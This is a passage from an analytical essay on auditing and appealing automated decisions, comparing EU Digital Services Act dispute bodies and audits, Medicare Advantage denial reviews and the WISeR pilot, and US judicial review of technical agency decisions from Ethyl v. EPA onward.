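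Appeals Centre Europe has less complete information. Its representative told the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna, in *Przybywa skarg na działania platform, pozasądowy organ ma pomóc*, that platforms had carried out about half of its decisions to restore or remove content in 2025. In its May 2026 report, the centre said it had made more than 1,000 rulings about hate speech and knew of only a handful that platforms had acted on. The two figures cover different cases and periods, and platforms still do not consistently tell the centre what they have done. X has sued the centre in Ireland for defamation and for allegedly misleading users about its powers.

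Platforms also complain about fees. Sullivan and colleagues, who take part in an industry working group on these disputes, trace the system to a laboratory experiment that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019. In the experiment, users paid a fee to challenge a moderation decision. If they won, the platform refunded the fee and paid the dispute body. This made the platforms' decisions more accurate.

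In the real system, bodies compete for users, which has driven the fee to zero. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it, and Hungary abolished a fee of about €10 in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the system now rewards quantity over quality. They are right that the experiment's results cannot be used to support a system with no user fee. But rulings in the experiment were also binding, and the EU dropped that feature too, which favoured the platforms.

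### What the auditors check

While dispute bodies look at single posts, Article 37 requires every very large platform to pay an independent firm to audit its compliance each year. The duty covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*, the European Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list of covered services in August 2026. Auditors give a positive, qualified or negative opinion on compliance with each obligation and recommend improvements.

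An auditor could test Facebook's complaint system by submitting a few hundred complaints about the removal of photographs that plainly comply with Meta's rules, then counting how many Facebook restored. In the first round of audits, published in late 2024, the accounting firm EY gave no opinion on Facebook's compliance with important parts of Article 20. EY reasoned that the Commission, which was investigating Facebook, might have evidence that contradicted EY's own. Holznagel points out that the Act contains no such exemption, and that audits are especially useful where regulators already suspect a problem. FTI Consulting audited X's handling of risks despite an open investigation and recorded several faults.

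EY had also agreed with Meta that it would not give legal interpretations. It used the Act's wording as its audit criteria and, where the wording was vague, added Meta's definition if there was one. Meta defined "without undue delay" as 72 hours, for example, and EY measured Meta against that deadline. X's 2025 audit report likewise makes X responsible for interpreting the Act's requirements and developing benchmarks. Glenn's review of Robodebt had a similar weakness, since he accepted the department's business rules as a fair statement of the law.

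The auditors' caution is understandable, because an accounting firm can't settle what the law means. Two firms might read the same vague word differently, and the Commission could later reject both readings. Holznagel accepts that audits would become more subjective if auditors interpreted the law, but thinks disagreement between auditors would be useful. An auditor could at least explain its reading and give a provisional opinion. Readers would then know whether Meta's preferred deadline of 72 hours was defensible.

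EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. On the duty to assess and reduce wider risks to society, auditors mostly checked that platforms had followed a procedure, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Of the nineteen services audited in that round, only X received a negative opinion on this duty.

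Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that negative opinions fell from 11 to 6 per cent of the total in the second round, although 19 platforms still received at least one. The figures come from KPMG, which audits TikTok and so has an interest in the audits' reputation. The fall may reflect better compliance, but auditors also find fewer breaches when they skip the obligations that platforms are most likely to have breached.

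Article 16(5) requires a platform to tell people who report a post what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. According to KPMG, this provision drew the most negative audit opinions, in 43 per cent of the second-round reports. An auditor can check compliance reliably by inspecting a sample of notices, since each notice either explains how to challenge the decision or does not.

Some auditors have openly disagreed with the platforms that pay them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this might drive people to less safe sites and threaten their privacy. FTI Consulting rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. FTI also found that the shopping site AliExpress had not shown that its measures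 against illegal and counterfeit goods worked well enough, although AliExpress rated its own fraud risk "very low".

But many auditors again declined to judge anything under investigation. KPMG gave no conclusion on the tools TikTok users need to report illegal content, and Deloitte left out seven risks at the fashion retailer Shein. The audits will probably have more gaps as the Commission opens more cases.

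The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 over advertising transparency and misleading verification badges, and has since fined AliExpress €550 million over unsafe and illegal goods. It settled a case about TikTok's advertising by accepting binding promises. These decisions can change how a platform treats millions of people, but the Commission does not use them to rule on individual posts.

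### Douek's case for judging the system

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek would regard the system-level part of this arrangement as more important. In her 2022 article *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, she argued that lawmakers wrongly picture moderation as a huge number of small court cases, in which someone applies a rule to a post and a higher authority corrects mistakes. Platforms make their most important choices earlier, when they design the software, set its thresholds, and decide which languages and kinds of harm get more staff. Mistakes are inevitable at this scale, so someone has to decide which ones to tolerate.

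Suppose a filter checks a million photographs, of which 10,000 break a nudity rule. At a high threshold, it removes 8,000 of those and 2,000 permitted ones. At a lower threshold, it removes 9,000 forbidden photographs and 5,000 permitted ones. The platform chooses the lower threshold, and 100 photographers appeal and get their pictures back. The other 4,900 permitted pictures stay down, and the filter keeps making the same mistakes. None of the 100 rulings decides whether removing 1,000 more forbidden pictures justified removing 3,000 more permitted ones.

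Figures from the dispute bodies support much of this. Appeals Centre Europe's 43,000 disputes in a year are very few compared with the 165 million decisions that users had contested with platforms. The people who reach it are also unrepresentative. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the disputes it has decided by reviewing the content, while many ordinary users have probably never heard of it. A regulator that relied only on these cases would learn most about the problems that well-organised groups had noticed.

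Ofcom's role is close to what Douek recommends. It has a drawback for users such as a British photographer, because correcting the filter helps people who post next year but does not restore a picture that Facebook has already removed or an account on which someone's income depends. In one Appeals Centre case, TikTok had banned a Romanian user for hate speech. The centre found that the post did not demean anyone from a protected group, and TikTok followed its recommendation to restore the post and cancel the penalty, which no audit could have done for the user.

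Rulings can also give reasons that other people can examine. User Rights publishes anonymised decisions, so a user with a similar post can see how the body applied the rule and decide whether to go to court. A default ruling does not help these users because it contains no reasoning about the post.

Individual disputes can also expose faults that a procedural audit would miss. The Slovak group digiQ brought disputes about posts attacking Roma, migrants, Muslims, Jews and gay and transgender people. The great majority were in Slovak, and either the platforms' filters had missed them or the platforms had not assessed them at all. The centre overturned the platform in 84 per cent of the cases it reviewed. Because digiQ chose the posts, this figure doesn't show how often platforms mishandle Slovak hate speech in general, but it gives a regulator good reason to test whether the platforms' filters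 work as well in Slovak as in English. An auditor who checked that Facebook had a hate-speech policy, trained moderators and a complaints form could easily have given it a positive opinion.

Facebook's complaint system is another example. EY's first audit left much of Article 20, which covers such systems, unexamined. In the year to March 2026, the centre reviewed 341 posts that Facebook had removed and found that 187 of the removals (55 per cent) were inconsistent with Meta's rules. These rulings cannot replace an audit, but the next auditor could use them as a starting point.

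Thomas Hughes, who runs the centre, makes a similar argument in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026). He has a stake in the system's success, but the Slovak cases support his argument. Douek is right that winning an appeal does not repair a filter, and the best response is to use appeals to identify the filters that need repair.

### Whether the rulings reach regulators and auditors

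Some rulings have reached regulators. In March 2026 the Commission and the board of national regulators invited Appeals Centre Europe to contribute to their report on wider risks from large platforms. The Centre sent cases from digiQ and from two other groups, one Polish and one focused on communities from the Balkans. The Act also lists carrying out dispute bodies' decisions as one way for a platform to reduce such risks, so a platform that ignores those decisions may have to explain what it is doing instead.

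Platforms must also publish how many disputes they faced, the outcomes and the share of decisions they carried out. Eder and colleagues suggest that regulators could investigate when these figures differ from the dispute bodies' own. This check would be useful because the audits have not made the platforms' data very trustworthy. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined nineteen audit reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified transparency information.

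It is harder to tell whether the rulings have changed what regulators do. In December 2026 the Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026). Appeals Centre Europe had published its findings on scams two weeks earlier. The accusation and the findings concern the same weakness, but the timing is not evidence that the disputes led to the accusation.

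The European Commission has at least begun to examine the dispute system itself. It held a workshop with large platforms and national regulators in October 2026. The next month it published an outside study, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which covers problems including the exchange of case information, fees and compliance with rulings. A wider evaluation of the DSA, due by November 2027, will also cover internal complaints and dispute bodies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*.

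The link to auditors is weaker. Auditors have checked whether platforms tell users about the dispute bodies, and X responded to a recommendation on this in its 2025 audit implementation report. But a platform could advertise the bodies prominently and still ignore all their decisions.

Auditors could make much better use of the rulings without any change in the law. The EU's audit rules require an auditor with reasonable doubts about compliance to run tests, including tests of algorithms, and Holznagel argues that substantial outside criticism can create such doubts. The Slovak rulings should be enough to create them. The auditor could take the disputed posts, ask the platform to trace what its filter and moderators did with each one, and then test a random sample of other Slovak posts to see how common the failure was.

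This would work only if platforms handed over the content. The Act requires them to engage with dispute bodies in good faith, and the Commission could treat a persistent failure to send disputed posts as a breach of that duty. Fining platforms for this would be better than making every default ruling binding. Appeals Centre Europe saw the content in fewer than 150 suspension cases, and it agreed with the platform in about 65 per cent of them. That share may be high because platforms sent the content mainly when they had a strong case. Even so, automatically restoring the thousands of accounts whose owners won by default would probably bring back many scammers and abusers along with the people whom platforms had wrongly banned.

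## Medicare insurers: expert re-review of samples and individual appeals

Dispute bodies for online content see only the cases that users bring them, so their overturn rates don't show how often platforms are wrong. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) avoided this problem in a study of private health insurers by drawing a random sample of their refusals, including ones nobody had challenged. The office hired coding experts and doctors to judge each refusal again. They found that about 13 per cent of the refused requests for care met the rules for coverage, but the inspector general had no power to reverse those refusals.

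### From a doctor's request to a federal court

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. More than half of enrollees now get it through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member. The insurer must cover everything traditional Medicare covers, but it keeps more of the money if it pays for less care.

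Insurers control costs partly through prior authorisation, which requires doctors to get approval before giving certain treatments. Software can compare a request with the insurer's criteria, approve the simple ones and send the rest to a nurse or doctor. Other programs make predictions. nH Predict, owned by the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient leaving hospital with earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need care in a nursing facility.

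Since January 2024, federal rules have required insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's history, their doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, explained a month later that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but may not stop paying because of that prediction alone. A doctor or another suitable professional must also review any refusal on medical grounds.

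A patient who disagrees with an insurer's refusal first asks the insurer to reconsider. If the insurer stands by its refusal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer hired by CMS. The patient can then appeal to an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal court, although the judge and the court hear only disputes above a minimum value. The independent reviewer, the judge and the Council all review the merits of the case, so they can order the insurer to pay.

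A patient whose insurer is about to stop paying for a nursing facility can file a separate fast-track appeal. If the patient loses, they can appeal further, but they may owe the facility for every extra day they stay.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those. That reversal rate can't be applied to all refusals, because most were never appealed and those that were may not be typical.

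The overturn rate on appeal doesn't establish the error rate across all denials. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, and patients appeal 100 of them and win 80, an overturn rate of 80 per cent. Even if the reviewers are always right, nobody has examined the other 900 denials. The error rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 8 per cent, if those 900 were all right, to 98 per cent, if they were all wrong. The same calculation with KFF's figures gives a range of about 10 to 98 per cent.

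The error rate is hard to place within that range because people do not appeal at random. Doctors may appeal mainly the strongest cases, which would make the overturn rate higher than the error rate. But a frail patient with an equally strong case may give up.

An appeal can also succeed because of new evidence. If 40 of the 80 patients who won sent in a scan that the insurer had never seen, the insurer may have judged those 40 files properly. Counting only mistakes on the original file would lower the bottom of the range to 4 per cent. All 80 refusals would still be legally incorrect, because the patients qualified on the true facts.

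### How the inspector general judged the denials again

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) covers 15 of the largest insurers, which had nearly 80 per cent of Medicare Advantage members. Each insurer listed every denial it had issued in the first week of June 2019. The office drew 250 refusals of prior authorisation and 250 refusals to pay for care already received from these lists. It removed 70 cases that were not true denials of Medicare benefits, such as duplicate bills, which left 247 prior authorisation refusals and 183 payment refusals.

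Coding experts compared each request with the rules the insurer had cited. If a case raised a medical question, a doctor in a suitable specialty read the patient's records. If that doctor thought the care was unnecessary, the study counted the denial as right. If the doctor thought it was necessary, or wanted advice, three doctors discussed the case and had to agree that the patient needed the care. A coding expert then checked that the request met Medicare's other requirements.

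The insurers had refused about 12,300 eligible requests for care that week, and the office estimated that 13.3 per cent of them, or 1,631, met Medicare's coverage rules. The figure for payment denials was 18.1 per cent. In one case, an insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare had no such limit, and the doctors concluded that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane.

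Some disagreements were about rules rather than medicine. One insurer refused a CT scan because the patient had not had an X-ray first. The doctors thought the scan was necessary, and under Medicare's policy no general rule required other tests first. But CMS let insurers add their own criteria if these were based on evidence and did not "contradict" Medicare's. The inspector general could not tell whether CMS would consider this refusal improper. Review by more doctors would not have settled this, because the question was what CMS's rule meant. CMS agreed to clarify it. Under the 2024 rules, insurers may use their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established.

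The study also found that appeals had corrected only a small share of wrongful refusals of care. In the sample, insurers reversed every wrongful refusal that someone appealed, but within three months they had reversed only about 343 of the estimated 1,631, or roughly one in five.

The 13 per cent figure applies only to refused requests. Insurers refused 5 per cent of prior authorisation requests in 2018. If that share was similar in 2019, they wrongly refused about 0.7 per cent of all requests, and an insurer could truthfully advertise that number instead. Because the sample contained no approvals, it could not show how often insurers paid for unnecessary care. The study also didn't compare software with human reviewers, so its result is not an algorithm's error rate.

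### How far to trust the 13 per cent

If the office had drawn a simple random sample of 250 denials and found 13 per cent wrong, the standard error would be the square root of 0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 250, or about 2.1 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval would extend 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 9 to 17 per cent. The published interval is wider, from 8.9 to 19.3 per cent, mainly because the office used a stratified sample, dividing the insurers into groups and sampling each group separately.

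| Insurers | Eligible denials that week | Cases reviewed | Denials each case represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with the most denials | 5,177 | 50 | 104 |
| Four in the middle | 4,582 | 77 | 60 |
| Nine with the fewest | 2,514 | 120 | 21 |

One wrong denial at either of the two largest insurers therefore raises the estimate by about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.2 at the smallest. If the true error rate were 13 per cent in every group, this design would be about as precise as a simple random sample of 175. Stratifying can make an estimate more precise if the auditor takes enough cases from the largest groups, but the HHS Office of Inspector General took fewer to spare those insurers the paperwork.

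The confidence interval also does not account for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose 130 of 1,000 denials are wrong, and a doctor misjudges one case in ten in each direction. The doctor will catch 117 of the wrong denials but also mark 87 of the 870 correct ones as wrong, making 204 in all. The apparent error rate is then about 20 per cent, when the true rate is 13. A sample ten times as large would narrow the interval but would not correct this error.

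If a panel of three doctors throws out nine in ten of the mistaken findings and keeps the correct ones, about 126 findings remain, which is close to the true number. But the panel may never see the 13 wrong denials that the first doctor missed. The inspector general's procedure was one-sided in this way, so it protected insurers from unfair blame better than it protected against missed errors. An auditor could measure the problem by having two doctors review some files separately and publishing how often they disagreed.

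### The claim that nH Predict is wrong 90 per cent of the time

In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises their claim that the company used nH Predict to deny care in breach of its insurance contracts. The 90 per cent error rate that their complaint gave for the tool, which many news reports repeated, is an overturn rate, based on the share of appealed denials that insurers or judges reversed.

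The complaint also said that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. If that figure and the 90 per cent reversal rate are both right, 10,000 denials would produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The error rate across all denials could then be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent. The allegation is more worrying because so few people appeal, but for the same reason the 90 per cent figure is almost useless as a measure of accuracy.

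The 0.2 per cent figure is probably too low for Medicare Advantage as a whole. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, insurers refused 1.5 million prior authorisation requests in 2018 and reversed 86,193 of those refusals on appeal, so people must have appealed at least 5.7 per cent of them.

It is also unclear whether a wrongful denial counts as the tool's mistake. A company spokesperson told Becker's that the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff tell families and carers what care a patient may need (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). But the news organisation STAT reported that managers had set clinical employees a target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

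One per cent of a projected 17-day stay is about four hours. An employee who had to meet that target for every patient could hardly consider individual circumstances. If the target applied to an average across patients, the employee could let one person stay longer, but only by sending others home sooner.

An auditor could test the tool much as the inspector general tested denials. Doctors who had not seen the predictions would read a random sample of files in which UnitedHealth stopped paying close to the predicted date, and say whether each patient still needed the care. They would do the same for similar patients whose insurer did not use the tool. A much higher error rate in the UnitedHealth group would be evidence against nH Predict.

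The court may not need any of this. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth said in its policy documents that its clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, so the main question is whether they did. A judge with no medical training can answer that from emails, staff targets and testimony, without deciding whether anyone needed another week of care.

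Getting those records has taken years. In March 2026 a magistrate judge wholly or partly granted the plaintiffs' requests for six of seven categories of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence to the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

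### WISeR: a vendor's fee for each refusal

Traditional Medicare has usually paid for treatment without requiring prior approval. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot in six states called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In each state a private company uses AI to review requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. A clinician must check a request before the company refuses it on medical grounds.

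CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) explains that CMS pays the companies for refusals but not for approvals. For each refusal, CMS takes what Medicare typically spends on the service in that area, deducts a percentage for the claims that Medicare was already refusing before the pilot, and pays the company 25 per cent of the rest. If the starting figure is $4,000 and the deduction is 10 per cent, the company earns $900. A poor quality score can reduce this by at most a tenth, to $810.

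CMS withholds or takes back the fee if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and succeeds, or later wins an appeal. This safeguard is sensible, but it doesn't penalise wrong refusals that are never overturned, and there may be many of them. If the company wrongly refuses 100 of these $4,000 procedures and doctors get 20 of the refusals reversed, it still earns $72,000 from the other 80, or $64,800 with the worst quality score.

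Formal appeals are also hard to obtain. A doctor can resubmit a request any number of times and ask to speak to a clinician at the company. But to appeal under Medicare, the doctor must treat the patient without approval, submit the bill and wait for Medicare to refuse it. Many doctors will not take that risk with an expensive procedure.

The digital rights group EFF sued for records of the pilot and published about 1,000 pages. According to EFF (2026), two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request until its software was ready. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that CMS asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or plans to correct problems.

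None of these numbers is an error rate. Virtix may have received many weak requests, while Innovaccer's policy would have prevented wrongful refusals but allowed useless treatment. Figures from Texas are a little more informative. The sleep medicine organisation AASM cites a Washington Post analysis in which the reviewing company approved 62 per cent of requests at first and 84 per cent after human review. So 22 of every 38 initial refusals, or 58 per cent, became approvals. Some of those requests may have been refused at first only because a document was missing.

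The health economists Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Steroid injections fell by 15 per cent relative to other states, and the other targeted services by 19.5 per cent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary.

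In a June letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), members of Congress asked CMS for approval, refusal and appeal figures for each state. Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* describes a letter in which they also asked when CMS would share the findings of its first WISeR audit. The figures would be useful, but even a complete set would not answer Neprash's question. CMS could answer it by having independent doctors read a random sample of refused and approved requests from each state.

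### Keeping some cases for people to decide

Reviewing a sample can show how many decisions are wrong, but not whether people would have done better without the software. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, proposed testing this with an experiment they call prospective benchmarking. An agency adopting a tool would have staff decide a random set of cases in the old way, then compare the results with those reached using the tool.

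Suppose a WISeR company receives 20,000 requests and CMS randomly sends 1,000 of them to clinicians who do not see the software's assessment. The clinicians refuse 20 per cent of the requests they review, and the company refuses 30 per cent of the rest. Because the requests were divided at random, the gap is good evidence that the company's process refuses requests that clinicians working alone would have approved.

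Agencies often make weaker comparisons. The Social Security Administration compared offices that had volunteered to group similar disability cases with offices that had refused. The volunteers may have done better simply because their managers were more enthusiastic. Random selection avoids this problem. Engstrom and Ho add that an ongoing benchmark would show when a model had gone out of date, let an agency test a contractor's system without seeing its code, and keep some staff in practice at deciding cases themselves.

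Engstrom and Ho also warn that staff who have worked with a tool may start looking only for the problems it flags, so their unaided decisions will miss the same problems it does. Staff who fear for their jobs may review the benchmark cases with unusual care to make the tool look bad, while those who like it may do the opposite. Engstrom and Ho suggest using teams that include people who did the job before the tool was introduced.

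A more basic problem is that the human decisions may be poor. Suppose the software and a clinician judge the same requests, each gets 20 per cent of them wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 32 per cent of the requests, and the disagreement won't show who is right. If both follow the same faulty manual, as the program and the caseworkers did in Ruth Hall's case, they may hardly disagree.

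*When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, a Psyche essay by the law professor Aziz Huq, describes a real example from Michigan. Between 2013 and 2015, a state system called MiDAS labelled 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and about 85 per cent of those labels were false. When staff worked with the system, about 44 per cent of the fraud findings were still false. A replacement whose fraud findings were false 40 per cent of the time would have beaten that human benchmark, but it would still have been terrible.

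The best design would combine both methods. An agency would randomly assign cases to the software or to unaided staff, and independent experts would then judge a sample from each group without knowing which group a case came from. This costs more than either method alone, but it would show the effect of the software and how often the decisions in each group were correct.

### Audits or appeals

Huq uses the Michigan case in a broader argument against relying on individual appeals. He cites research, starting with the psychologist Paul Meehl's in 1954, that found that adding human judgement to a simple statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes. He also expects wealthier and better-informed people to appeal more, whether or not the tool made an error in their case. They may persuade a reviewer to reverse a correct decision.

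Individual appeals could make an evenly distributed error unequal. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses care to 60 patients who have relatives to help them and 60 who live alone. Half of the first group appeal and win, but only a tenth of those living alone do. That leaves 30 patients with helpful relatives without care, compared with 54 who live alone.

Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated instrument" and have mandatory audits or an ombudsman enforce it. The auditor would ask how often the system erred, whether vulnerable groups bore more of the errors, and whether its designers could justify their choices given the best technology available. In Psyche he calls this a matter for regulation rather than litigation.

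Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in their 2021 article *The Right to Contest AI* that regulating systems is not a substitute for letting people dispute decisions about themselves. A challenge can correct a mistake and hold the decision-maker to account, and allowing one treats the person affected as someone who deserves an answer.

The inspector general's findings support parts of both arguments. Huq is right that appeals miss most errors, since insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrongful refusals after three months. But everyone in the sample who appealed a wrongful refusal won, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that human review mostly adds mistakes. Meehl compared predictions, whereas many of these appeals concerned a misread rule or an overlooked document, errors that a second reader can often correct.

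An audit also would not have got anyone a scan in time. One cancer patient waited five weeks for a CT scan before an appeal succeeded.

The better response to unequal appeals is to make appealing easier. A Medicare Advantage insurer that rejects an appeal must already send the case to the independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. Congress could extend this rule to the first refusal of a few urgent and expensive treatments, so that patients living alone would get the same review as those with relatives to help them.

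### Where an auditor should look

An auditor with a limited budget also has to choose which decisions to examine. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) models this choice mathematically. In the model, a company builds a prediction algorithm, and a regulator with different aims must oversee it. The algorithm is too complex for the regulator to understand in full, so the regulator sees only a simplified description based on a few variables.

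The regulator could ban complex algorithms and allow only ones it can fully understand. This prevents the company from hiding anything, but it sacrifices accuracy. The regulator could instead allow a complex algorithm and ask for either the description that best summarises its average behaviour or a description of the parts where the company's interests are most likely to conflict with the public's. In the model, the targeted description generally works better. A ban is best only if the conflict of interest is large or simple algorithms perform nearly as well as complex ones.

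They tested the idea on credit data, training a model on more than 200,000 borrowers. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Regulation based on average behaviour cut the gap to 0.9 points, and regulation targeted at the disparity cut it almost to zero. Restricting the lender to a very simple model reduced the gap by only one point and made its predictions considerably worse.

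For a Medicare insurer, the most likely conflict is over expensive care. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, traditional Medicare paid an average of $20,124 for a stay in a rehabilitation hospital in 2018, $11,592 for a nursing facility and $3,089 for care at home. An insurer can save thousands of dollars by deciding that a patient could manage at home.

Suppose an insurer handles 900 requests for cheap services and 100 for nursing care. It wrongly refuses nine of the cheap requests and 30 of the nursing requests, an overall rate of 3.9 per cent, which may sound tolerable. An auditor who examined all 100 nursing requests would find the 30 wrong refusals, while a random sample of 100 from all the requests would include only about ten for nursing care, perhaps three of them wrongly refused.

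The inspector general grouped insurers by size rather than by type of care, and found too few wrongful denials to estimate separate rates for nursing care or scans. Its report recommended that CMS consider targeting future audits at services with a history of wrongful denials, which is consistent with the model. CMS should still check a small random sample of all other services, because an insurer that knew the targets could save money by wrongly denying care that wasn't targeted.

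The model also suggests that the conflict of interest in WISeR may be too large for better audits to fully control, because its companies earn fees only by refusing requests. Paying them the same fee for every properly reviewed request would reduce the conflict directly.

### What the auditor can do about a wrong denial

The inspector general's office could measure correctness by hiring people with the right expertise. It did not need to be a medical body or have the power to decide cases. Some insurers reversed denials anyway while preparing their files for the study. One insurer found that its software had entered the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapist. The insurer paid the $108 bill and reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims.

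There are good reasons not to let such an auditor reverse decisions itself. The doctors worked only from records that the insurers had supplied, and patients had no hearing in the study. But when three doctors find that an insurer was wrong to refuse a patient, correcting the decision should not depend on the insurer noticing the mistake. The auditor could send each of these cases to Medicare's independent reviewer, who can hear from both sides and order the insurer to pay.

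## Courts reviewing technical decisions: from Ethyl v. EPA to "deference to audit"

The inspector general could hire doctors to re-examine insurers' refusals, but judges reviewing a technical decision usually have only the agency's file and the parties' arguments, and they may never have studied the subject. American judges have disagreed for fifty years about how closely they should examine the science. Their best-known exchange came in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about lead in petrol.

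### Two judges on leaded petrol

The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA told refiners to cut the lead in gasoline in stages, to an average of half a gram per gallon by 1979. It conceded that the evidence did not show that lead from exhaust harmed people by itself, but argued that exhaust added significantly to the lead people absorbed from other sources.

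A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down because it thought the EPA had misjudged the medical evidence. The full court then reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four.

The opinions, available on Justia, describe one of the disputed studies. A scientist at Ethyl, one of the companies challenging the rule, had studied eight children with suspected high lead levels. Six did have high levels, but none had an unusual amount of lead-210, an isotope more common in dust from the air than in paint. The scientist concluded that the children had not swallowed such dust. The EPA objected that the scientist had not measured how much lead-210 the children took in from food and air. The majority added that six children might not be typical, and held that the EPA could reasonably discount the study. A reader who knows no chemistry can follow this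 argument, though few such readers could have designed the test.

Chief Judge David Bazelon and Judge Harold Leventhal both voted to uphold the rule but disagreed about how judges should review scientific evidence. Bazelon wrote that review of such evidence by "technically illiterate judges is dangerously unreliable". He expected judges with opposing views to reach simplistic conclusions that merely sounded plausible. He thought judges should instead require agencies to follow procedures that exposed their reasoning to scientists and the public. He accepted that a court might sometimes find a scientific decision irrational, but wanted judges to be slow to do so.

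Leventhal thought this came close to giving up, and summarized his own position as "Restraint, yes, abdication, no." He argued that Congress had given agencies wide powers on the understanding that courts would check that they used them lawfully and rationally. Judges therefore had to learn enough to follow an agency's reasoning, as they already did in patent cases, but they should still uphold a rational decision they would not have made themselves.

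The facts of the case support Leventhal's position. The EPA had published its final health report on the same day as the rule, without a formal comment period. The lapse was more serious the more heavily the EPA had relied on the report's new studies, and the judges could not tell how heavily it had relied on them without looking at the science. Bazelon criticised the EPA's record of its procedure but was satisfied that the companies had not suffered. The four dissenters thought the lapse was a reason to reject the rule.

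### Deference on law and deference on fact

The Supreme Court rejected Bazelon's approach two years later in *Vermont Yankee* (1978). Patricia Wald, who later sat on the same appeals court, explains in *Thirty Years of Administrative Law in the D.C. Circuit* that he would have let courts order cross-examination and other procedures that the Administrative Procedure Act did not require. According to Wald, lawyers generally think *State Farm* (1983) vindicated Leventhal's "hard look" review, which requires an agency to show that it considered the important issues and to give adequate reasons for its choice.

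The Supreme Court also said, in *Baltimore Gas* (1983), that courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". It upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant environmental effect.

*Chevron* (1984) established deference on questions of law, as distinct from technical fact, in a dispute about what counted as a "stationary source" of air pollution. Courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the opinion, reportedly told his colleagues, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The law professor Nicholas Caputo quotes the remark in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a proposal for reforming judicial review.

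In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, but they still defer to agencies on technical facts. If the leaded petrol case came up today, judges would decide whether "will endanger" requires proof of harm or also covers a serious risk. They would ask only whether the EPA's estimate of how much exhaust lead reached children was reasonable. Likewise, an American judge reviewing a program like Robodebt would decide whether the law allowed income averaging, but might defer to officials on how well a statistical model predicted income.

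The case for deferring to agencies on questions of fact has weakened a little since June 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could no longer protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. A commissioner who could be dismissed over an unwelcome finding is less clearly exercising independent judgement.

### Must a non-specialist stop at procedure?

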